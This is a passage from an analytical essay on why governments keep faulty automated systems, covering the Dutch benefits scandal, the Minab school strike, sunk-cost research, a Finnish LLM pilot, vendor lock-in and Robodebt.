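In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax office's benefits division used a machine-learning model from 2013 to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. But the best-known internal warning was about an investigation that people had started and run.

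That investigation, called CAF-11 Hawaï, began with reports from public health services that supposedly contained signs of fraud. It targeted a childminding agency, and the benefits division then acted against parents who used it. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned after questions in parliament, traces what happened to the warning. PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers and searched the digital files of 53, but it did not judge anyone's conduct.

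#### March 2017

Sandra Palmen became the benefits division's coordinator for technical and legal standards in September 2016. Late that year one of its managers asked her to look at CAF-11, partly because the National Ombudsman had begun investigating it. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, rejected the tax office's appeal against one of the parents. Two days later Palmen wrote a memo that criticised the division's handling of the case and proposed finding a solution for the parents and agreeing compensation.

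Palmen sent her memo to a member of the division's management team on 13 March. A second member called it important and said the director should have it, but asked for one change. Palmen had written that she had not been involved in the decision to appeal and would have advised against it. The revised sentence still criticised the decision, saying that the division could or should have made "a different choice", but readers could no longer tell that the division had appealed without consulting its own expert.

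The warning reached the management team, which discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up a working group to negotiate with a lawyer for some of the parents. The group objected that Palmen's proposed settlement would unfairly take away the parents' right to appeal. But the division also insisted that parents produce evidence before it would pay compensation, even though demands for evidence had caused many of their problems. The lawyer wanted a single sum for all of the parents and suspended the talks in June. A second group redesigned the division's procedures, which took until June 2018.

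The government later told parliament that at least ten officials had certainly received the memo in 2017. PwC found no sign that it had gone above the benefits division.

#### Why later searches missed it

Nobody had sent the memo to the management team's secretary, so it never entered the filing system. It had no date, addressee, author's name or signature. Over the next three years, several people who were looking for exactly this kind of document failed to find it or had a reason to leave it out:

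- In autumn 2018 the tax office's own auditors searched a network drive to check that parliament had received complete information about CAF-11. They searched the names of files and folders, not the text inside them, and did not find the memo.
- On 4 June 2019 a team leader reported that the original investigation had been unsound. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. An official who knew Palmen asked her, and she sent the memo the same day. A draft fact sheet mentioned it, but on 7 June officials replaced that sheet with one on another subject.
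- In March 2020 the central government's auditors learned of the memo two days before they published a report on such investigations. They decided that it fell outside their scope and told them nothing new.
- In July 2020 a parliamentary inquiry asked for documents addressed to the deputy director-general or anyone more senior. The memo did not qualify, according to a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives. The government conceded that it should have shared the memo sooner.

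PwC found no clear explanation for the missing fact sheet. The officials it interviewed thought the reference had probably disappeared because colleagues had established that the memo never reached the top of the ministry. This cannot be checked against minutes because officials kept only lists of action points from that week's meetings, as another answer to the Tweede Kamer confirms. The older sheet survived in the archive, attached to a note for Snel, so if leaving it out of the final set was an attempt to conceal it, the attempt was not thorough.

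If the officials were right, senior people were not shown the memo in 2019 because it had not reached them in 2017. The inquiry's request had a similar effect. It asked for senior officials' papers, which is a sensible way to find out what they knew but misses every warning that never reached them.

Parliament received part of the memo in October 2020 and all of it that December, more than three and a half years after Palmen wrote it. The inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), came out the same month and concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

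If ministers had read Palmen's memo earlier, it might not have changed much. They could already tell from the Ombudsman's critical report on CAF-11, published in August 2017, that something was wrong, yet in March 2019 Snel still assumed that there had been signs of fraud by the parents. But a memo by the division's own expert would have been harder to dismiss than criticism from outside.

Palmen later became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents. In September 2025 the benefits office warned in an internal memo that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents about their cases. De Kruif reports in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* that a spokesperson for her ministry said the memo never reached her.

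### The analyst's note about the school in Minab

In late February 2026, at the start of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the American investigation. The US had classified the building as a naval facility before it became a school.

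An intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but nobody updated its entry. The analyst may well have thought that recording the changes was enough to report them. Nobody seems to have suppressed the note or been afraid to pass it on.

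The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and its automated replacement is years late. Congress's audit office publicly reported long-standing deficiencies in the database in 2020, but the warning about this one building had not reached the people choosing targets.

#### How much AI had to do with it

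The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps personnel plan strikes. The Decoder reports that the system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Many people therefore suspected that AI had picked the school.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported a different explanation from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. They said analysts missed a new wall and entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings,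 so even a simple automated search might have flagged the school.

Later reporting gives AI a larger role. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) draws on press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

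These accounts can all be partly true. Software that never selected the school could still have made the old mistake more dangerous by increasing the number of targets people had to check. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days and warned that the military had underfunded human review of lethal decisions. An AI system that reads only the official database would also repeat the database's errors, however well it reasons. None of this shows that haste or trust in AI caused this strike. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon had ordered leaders to remove barriers to fielding, but the strategy was only seven weeks old, and no public evidence connects it to the school.

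The official findings could settle some of these questions, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. One important unknown is whether commanders used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt it without older images to compare.

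Some targeting experts want to connect the databases and have AI compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps, then flag anything odd for a person to review. This could have shown that the database contradicted the school's public listings. It would also give reviewers more flags to examine. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

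## Sunk costs and the decision to carry on

Someone who can stop a system may decide to keep it even after being warned about it. The VA, for example, relaunched its claims-sorting tool a month after its own adviser had warned that the promised gains weren't real. An owner who carries on after such a warning may be committing the sunk cost fallacy by letting money already spent influence the decision. She may also be protecting her career, or she may be right that stopping would be worse.

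### Which costs should count

A sunk cost is money, time or reputation already spent that no later decision can recover. The organisation has lost it whether it stops or carries on, so the decision should depend only on what is still to come:

carry on only if future benefits > future costs + future harms

Suppose an agency has spent $40 million on a system, needs another $10 million to finish it, and expects the finished system to be worth $6 million. The agency should stop, because finishing would lose a further $4 million. Finishing won't bring back the $40 million, though a manager may object that stopping would waste it.

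The same rule can justify finishing a project that looks like a disaster. If the finished system were worth $12 million, the agency should finish it, even though the total spending would reach $50 million. The overspending is a good reason to question whoever approved the project, but not to cancel it.

In critical functions, harms can reverse the decision to finish a system. If the $12 million system would also do $3 million of damage to people it wrongly accused of fraud, the agency should not finish it. Those people bear the damage, so it won't appear in the agency's budget unless somebody estimates it.

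Uncertainty can make it sensible to persist for a while, even with the $6 million system. Suppose the agency can spend $1 million on a trial that has a 30% chance of revealing a version worth $15 million. That version would still cost $10 million to finish, so it would bring a gain of $5 million. In millions of dollars, the trial's expected gain is

0.3 × (15 − 10) − 1 = 0.5

The trial will probably fail, but it is worth running as long as the agency stops after a failure. If the agency would finish the $6 million version regardless of the result, it would lose $4 million in the other 70% of cases, and the plan would lose $2.3 million on average.

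A failed trial should also make the agency less hopeful about the next one. Suppose the 30% chance of success comes from a 50% chance that a good version exists and a 60% chance that a trial will find it if it does. The trial then has a 70% chance of failing, which includes a 20% chance that a good version exists but the trial misses it. After a failure, the chance that a good version exists is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. A second trial would then have only about a 17% chance of success and would lose about $140,000 on average. The argument that justified the first trial doesn't justify later ones, although the agency could still use it to defend them.

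### Planes, theatre tickets and ski trips

Many people break the continuation rule, at least in hypothetical cases. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Other students read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee wanted to use its last $1 million of research funds on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

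The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sunk costs. In the first version, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it pays for a cheap one. Arkes and Blumer tried to fix this by raising the price of the employee's plane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But those students were deciding whether to spend $10 million, while the first group had only $1 million left to spend. No group was asked about completing a $10 million plane for $1 million without having already paid the other $9 million. Someone who ignores sunk costs entirely might pay $1 million to finish a plane that she would never have started for $10 million.

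Students who had already invested also gave the plane a higher chance of financial success, 41% on average compared with 34% among those who had not. If past spending makes an owner too optimistic, she can apply the rule honestly and still get the wrong answer.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They randomly gave some buyers of $15 theatre season tickets a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment had only 54 usable participants, and the early difference was significant only in tests that looked for an effect in one direction.

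In a third scenario, students had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. When both trips were free prizes, 44 of 86 students still chose the one worth $100. These students had no sunk cost to recover, so they must have had another reason. Perhaps they believed that an expensive trip must be better.

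Studying economics did not seem to help. When the researchers gave the original ski question to students whose economics course had covered sunk costs, 20 of 61 chose the $100 trip, about the same share as students who had never studied economics.

Later research supports a real but limited sunk cost effect. In an experiment in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's tendency to overvalue whatever they own. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later studies and confirmed two.

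### Staw's experiment on personal responsibility

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Barry Staw introduced the idea in a 1976 experiment that tested whether people are more reluctant to abandon a failing course of action that they chose themselves.

In Staw's experiment, participants played an executive at a struggling company that was giving extra development money to one of two product lines. Some chose the line themselves, and others read that somebody else had chosen it. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line did either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two. People gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves.

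This result has been hard to reproduce. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) reran the experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing well, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference.

The rerun left out one step, in which Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. If defending a decision helps commit people to it, this omission could explain the different result. Staw's original study would then also be more relevant to organisations, where whoever champions a system has to justify it many times.

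Other tests have had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and when they were responsible for the investment. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral that found a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse effect in the same people's behaviour during a task. People can therefore also quit too early because of what they have spent.

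### Bias, self-protection or a sensible bet

Arkes and Blumer thought that people persist mainly because they don't want to appear wasteful. They also drew on prospect theory, in which each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. In a rough version, the pain of a loss or the pleasure of a gain is the square root of its size in millions of dollars.

Suppose a manager has lost $40 million and can spend another $10 million for a 15% chance of recovering all $50 million. On average, this gamble loses $2.5 million. Suppose also that the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in millions. If she stops, her pain is √40, or 6.3. If she gambles, she has an 85% chance of a pain of √50, or 7.1, and a 15% chance of none, which averages 6.0, so she carries on. A new manager who doesn't count the old loss as her own sees an 85% chance of losing $10 million and a 15% chance of gaining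 $40 million. If the pleasure of a gain follows the same square-root rule, the gamble gives her an average net pain of 1.7. Stopping gives her none, so she stops.

A study of California banks fits this account. Staw, Barsade and Koput reported in 1997 that after senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and to write more of them off.

But self-protection would produce the same pattern. A manager who writes off a loan she approved has to answer for it, whereas her successor can blame her, and may write off too much so that later results look better. Trouble at a bank could also cause both the departures and the write-offs. Dunegan tested separating first and later decisions in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it as a way to reduce escalation.

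It helps to know which explanation is right, because a biased manager might change her mind if shown the arithmetic, while a manager who expects to lose her job if she stops may already understand it. By carrying on, she postpones the announcement, perhaps until she has moved to another post, and her employer pays for the delay.

Politicians can argue from sunk costs without believing the argument. In 1981 Senator Denton said that ending a waterway project after $1.1 billion of spending would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the project's supporters may have had other motives, but they find it significant that the senators expected this argument to persuade people.

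In a 1995 case study of a software project that kept absorbing money without reaching its goal, Mark Keil attributed its persistence to a mix of project, psychological, social and organisational factors. In 2000 Keil, Mann and Rai used a survey of IT auditors to estimate that 30% to 40% of information-systems projects escalate to some degree. That estimate depends on hindsight, since auditors are more likely to call a decision to continue "escalation" if the project later failed.

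Persistence is sometimes reasonable. Northcraft and Wolf argued in 1984 that many experiments on the subject don't show irrational behaviour. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because each minute makes the bus more likely to come soon. That reasoning doesn't apply to a troubled software project if nobody knows whether a working version will ever arrive.

The experiments suggest that sunk-cost bias is real but probably too weak and inconsistent to explain, by itself, why agencies keep faulty systems for years. In the Phoenix launch, officials worried about the money and the pay advisers they would need to keep the old system going, which are future costs rather than sunk ones. Self-protection and the lack of an alternative are at least as plausible as explanations in such cases, and neither depends on faulty reasoning about sunk costs.

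### A Finnish AI tool that survived its own tests

*AI innovation at the boundaries* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) gives an unusually close account of persistence with a generative AI project. The researchers followed a team in a Finnish public organisation for nearly a year and a half as it used a large language model to build a tool for claims specialists, who had to find their way through scattered and constantly changing benefit guidance.

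According to Devdiscourse's *When AI doesn't work, why do governments still deploy it?* (2026), the tool combined a database of internal documents, a search engine and a chatbot that wrote answers linked to the guidelines. Its answers lacked accuracy, precision and consistency. After five major rounds of experiments it was still unreliable, but the project reached the pilot stage.

#### The nine justifications

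Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept the project going. Five were about the tool, and four were about how the team worked and the beliefs behind it, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration, even when AI tools fail*. The last column of this table suggests how the organisation could have checked each claim.

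| Justification | What supporters claimed | What could have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Specialists would work faster and more consistently | Timing similar claims with and without the tool |
| Cost savings | The organisation would spend less | Comparing the full cost per claim |
| Employee well-being | Specialists would carry less mental load | Asking specialists after they had used it, including the time they spent checking answers |
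| Fairness | Citizens would get more equal and transparent decisions | Giving the same claim to several specialists |
| Desirability | People in the organisation wanted the tool | A survey, although a popular tool can still be wrong |
| Four justifications about process and ideology | Speed, bold initiative and experimentation were good in themselves | Very little, since even a failed test counts as an experiment |

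Appeals to efficiency, well-being and fairness were especially persuasive together. Choroszewicz and Rannisto say in *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, their summary of the study, that this combination suited a Nordic welfare state because it linked the organisation's performance to protecting workers and treating citizens fairly. People who questioned the tool could therefore seem to oppose all three.

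Much of the tool's appeal came from the version the team imagined. In terms of the continuation rule, supporters kept counting the full benefits of a working tool without lowering their estimate of the chance of getting one.

#### What happened to the failures

The team treated failures as a normal part of innovation and as lessons for the next round. As problems continued, it focused less on the tool's answers and more on conditions such as users' training, how they wrote their questions, the format of documents and the organisation's "AI readiness". Some of these explanations may have been right, since a search tool works worse on badly organised documents. But a team can always find another condition to improve, so none of them gave the organisation a reason to stop.

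The claims specialists could best judge whether an answer was useful. But according to the University of Eastern Finland, the innovators asserted authority over how the tool developed. They contrasted the flexibility of innovation with the controlled routines of frontline work. Devdiscourse reports that the innovators sometimes described frontline staff as resistant or lacking in digital skills.

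The technology made the argument harder to settle. Choroszewicz and Rannisto point out that when nobody could tell why the tool had failed, it was also hard to say what would count as a decisive reason to stop. The team could also hope that better language models would arrive from outside and solve the problem, though that hope was disappointed several times during the study.

The hope had some basis. Much of the fieldwork took place before July 2024, when the two researchers presented early findings in *Boundary work and justification practices around GenAI in the Finnish public sector*, and language models have improved greatly since. A new model can justify a new trial even after several failures, because the earlier results are weaker evidence of how it will perform. But the organisation could also have paused the project and run the same test questions on each new model as it came out,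 which would have cost much less than keeping a team at work in the meantime.

This case shows that an organisation can keep a project going without anyone concealing bad results. The team knew the tool was unreliable and had a respectable reason to continue after each test. But this is a single case, as the ethnographers interpreted it, and it doesn't show how often AI projects continue on justifications alone, or that continuing was the wrong decision financially.

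### Lock-in and the cost of leaving

Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could challenge a plant's licence. They call his reasoning irrational. But building most of a plant reduces the future cost of finishing it, which may then be small compared with what the plant will earn. A government that ignored sunk costs completely might therefore still let the company finish.

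Software suppliers can do something similar. Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would cost a customer so much that it stays even though it would prefer another product. The customer may have to move its data, retrain its staff and run two systems at once. These are future costs, so they belong in the decision:

leave only if the extra value of the alternative > the cost of leaving

Suppose an agency's present system is worth $5 million a year after running costs, a rival system would be worth $8 million, and switching costs $12 million. The extra $3 million a year would repay the cost of switching in four years. The agency should stay if it will need a system for only three years, but if it will need one for ten, it should switch, and it will be $18 million better off. Managers who look only at next year's budget will see a $12 million cost and a $3 million gain, and each year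 they will decide to stay.

This comparison should also include the harms of a bad system. Lock-in can make it cheaper for an agency to keep the system while its errors continue to harm patients or claimants.

#### The Veterans Affairs health record contract

Since 2018 the VA has been replacing its electronic health record system with one from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The new system is ordinary software used for a critical function. The original contract had a ceiling of $10 billion. In 2022 Oracle's Mike Sicilia told the Senate that the company would deliver the system "without exceeding the contracted cost" and fix performance problems at its own expense.

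In 2026, when spending had almost reached the contract's ceiling, the VA raised the ceiling to $27 billion and extended the contract to 2031, as Will (2026) reported in *House committee votes to subpoena Oracle after fiery hearing*. Members of the House Veterans' Affairs Committee said they had learned of this from the press. On 2 September they voted 19–0 to subpoena Sicilia, now Oracle's co-chief executive, and its chairman, Larry Ellison.

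The VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, told the committee that the rollout was on schedule and that the department would not ask for more money for this contract. But Congress's audit office said the department had not fully implemented 14 of the office's 18 recommendations.

The increase was partly foreseeable. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses put the programme's lifetime cost at $49.8 billion, including $32.7 billion to implement it. Lawrence's estimate is about $48 billion. These totals may include work outside Oracle's contract, but they suggest that $10 billion was never a realistic price for the whole change.

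Sicilia appeared before the committee on 19 November. He and a colleague, Seema Verma, blamed the increase on a larger scope, delays during the pandemic, early customisation and inadequate infrastructure, according to Will's *A ‘signal’ to government contractors* (2026). Sicilia said that if the government doesn't think the system has value for veterans, "they should by no means continue to fund the program".

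That is close to the continuation rule, but it omits the cost of leaving. Each hospital that moves to the new system raises that cost, because the VA would have more records to transfer and more staff to retrain if it later abandoned the system. To judge the contract, Congress would need to know this cost, the value of the best alternative, and how much of the extra $17 billion the VA could still avoid spending. The money already spent matters only as evidence about whether to believe the new estimate.

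Congress would also need to know about harm to patients. Representative Nancy Mace asked how many patient safety tickets were more than 90 days old, and Verma estimated 1,000 to 1,800. Verma also said such tickets take weeks, if not days, to resolve, which is hard to reconcile with their age. The count doesn't show how many patients were at risk.

#### Free upgrades for federal agencies

A free product can lock in a customer that has no money at stake. After a series of cyberattacks, President Biden asked technology companies in 2021 to help improve the government's security. Microsoft offered federal agencies its more advanced security tools free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them, according to a ProPublica investigation based partly on interviews with eight former employees.

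The consultants were essential to the plan. An earlier free trial of a single tool had attracted less interest than Microsoft wanted, and a former salesperson explained that customers often don't use free software because installing it and retraining staff is so much trouble. Once the consultants had done that work, replacing the tools would mean doing it again. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival products as "redundant", which left the agencies with fewer alternatives.

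When the free period ended, the Department of Defense and many civilian agencies began to pay. The licence that included these tools had a retail price nearly 60% higher than the one many federal employees had used before. The agencies had not paid for the upgrades during the free period, so they had no licence fees to write off. They stayed because of the cost of switching, although some may have liked the tools.

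Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent request from the administration, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that it had no guarantee they would buy anything. The offer gave agencies stronger security tools quickly. But a former sales leader told ProPublica that getting customers to renew was explicitly "the end game", and a vice-president had asked staff to forecast which customers would become paying users.

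In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares this offer with agreements the Trump administration announced in 2025 to give agencies AI tools at "government-friendly pricing". The comparison is a warning and doesn't show that these agencies are already locked in. Switching can be fairly cheap if staff use an AI model only to draft text or answer questions, particularly if the agency has kept its own test cases and can try them on a rival model. Switching becomes much more expensive once AI agents work directly in the agency's databases and the people who used to do the job have left.

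## How outside challenges are deflected, and what finally stops a faulty system

If nobody inside an organisation stops a faulty system, people outside it can complain, appeal or sue. Australians did all three over Robodebt, but the government kept the scheme for about three years after a tribunal first rejected its method, which was simple enough for anyone to check with a pocket calculator.

Robodebt ran on what the Royal Commission called "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, so it involved no learned model. An agency that uses a learned model can more easily respond to a ruling against it by saying that the next case is different, so the tactics that protected Robodebt might protect an AI system for longer.

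### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, or $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The tax office's record shows $26,000 for the year. Income averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each.

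To calculate the resulting debt, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 (real benefit rules are more complicated).

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $100 |
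| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,200. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would make the bill $5,720. She owes nothing.

The tax record in this example is accurate. The mistake is assuming that she earned the money evenly, which is often wrong for people who move in and out of work. Australian law also based the benefit on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that help arrived when they had no income.

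According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, treating a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for exact pay records. Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, with as little staff involvement as possible. If someone did not reply or could not explain the mismatch, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

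### From legal advice to the budget

The idea appeared in a Human Services minute in June 2014, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. In November, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging did not comply with the law.

The warning initially reached ministers, in a February 2015 briefing that said the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. Eleven days later, a draft budget proposal said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

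The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, and Robodebt accounted for most of the savings. Making averaging lawful would have meant retroactively changing the rules under which people had received their benefits. The Royal Commission thought that parliament and the public would certainly have resisted this.

Investigators disagree about who knew that the proposal was misleading. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had engaged in corrupt conduct by telling Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging.

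The watchdog cleared Morrison. His portfolio had put forward 51 budget proposals that year, and ministers relied on summaries and a checklist signed by departmental heads. This fairly describes how little time ministers have, but it also means one wrong answer on a checklist was enough to remove the legal warning. The watchdog concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law.

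### How the Ombudsman came to vouch for the scheme

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department after it wrote to them. Some of the others had moved, and some no longer checked their online accounts. The low response implied that a full launch would produce debts based on averaging for most recipients. The department launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

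Newspapers and social media filled with accounts of false debts. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme.

Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new opinion in which one of its own lawyers said the government could use averaging "as a last resort". The opinion cited no law or court decision in support. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but said that Human Services had since changed the process by letting people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because people could already correct the data under the original plan.

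The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that Robodebt's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements", and the online system resumed. Ministers cited this report in answer to critics for the next two years. The investigation could have stopped the scheme, but the investigators had depended on the department for their evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

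### Rulings that the public never saw

People with a Robodebt could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and many won. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases from 2016 onwards in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances but did not consider the relevant law.

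These appeals, like those over MiDAS, can't show an error rate, but the tribunal's legal objection to averaging did not depend on who had appealed. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

Carney's rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, which held private hearings and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, but the government did not appeal. Human Services followed the tribunal's order in each case and kept averaging other people's income. Elizabeth Bundy, the official who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

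The department had reason to appeal these rulings, because they rejected the method itself and it disagreed with them. Its agreement with Social Services required it to refer such cases so that officials could consider an appeal. The 114 decisions in favour of averaging were a further reason to ask a higher body to settle the question. Agencies can usually justify not appealing, since most losses concern the facts of one case and a second hearing is hard on someone living on benefits.

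In September 2017 Carney learned by email that his time on the tribunal was over. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 Carney published an article criticising averaging. That article and another adverse ruling led Social Services to ask a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In a draft received in August 2018, the firm said that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

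### The court cases that ended averaging

In 2019 two women took their debts to the Federal Court, where the government risked a public ruling on the method.

The first challenger was Madeleine Masterton. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that averaging her income could not establish her debt, because it had varied. The department could have defended the method in court, but it instead recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping this would end the case.

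The government's lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser on such questions, for an opinion. The department did so, and in September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the same period. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

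The Royal Commission credits these two cases with finally changing the government's position. The Solicitor-General's opinion added little to what department lawyers had written five years earlier, but the government could not easily ignore it while a judge was waiting for an answer.

### Repayments and the settlement of 2026

The announcement did not cancel the old debts. A class action began the same day, and in May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part that sought repayment. Only then did the government promise to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

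Murphy, the judge in the class action, approved a settlement of about $112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents the claimants had lacked, and their lawyers appealed in September 2024.

On 23 June 2026 another judge set aside the orders approving the first settlement and approved a much larger one, which added $475 million in compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). He also let the claimants add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly abuse their powers. Because the government settled, no trial tested that claim. People who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone with a Robodebt can now claim too.

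The settlement comes to $548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). About 125,000 people are due to share the compensation, which averages about $3,500 each after the litigation funder takes $35 million, though individual payments will vary. Parliament passed a bill in September to exempt the payments from certain tax and benefit rules (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The funder has appealed over its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

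SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about the same figure, so most of that "cost" may be money the government had no right to claim. The settlements alone cost about $660 million.

The anti-corruption watchdog at first declined to investigate any of the six people. It reconsidered after an inspector found that the watchdog's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. It then found two officials corrupt. Both had retired, and neither will face prosecution as a result of the investigation, because important admissions they made to the watchdog are inadmissible in a criminal court and it judged the remaining evidence insufficient.

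### Four ways to keep a challenge from spreading

Robodebt's defenders used four methods that other organisations can use too. None of them requires anyone to lie, although some officials did.

#### Settling individual cases

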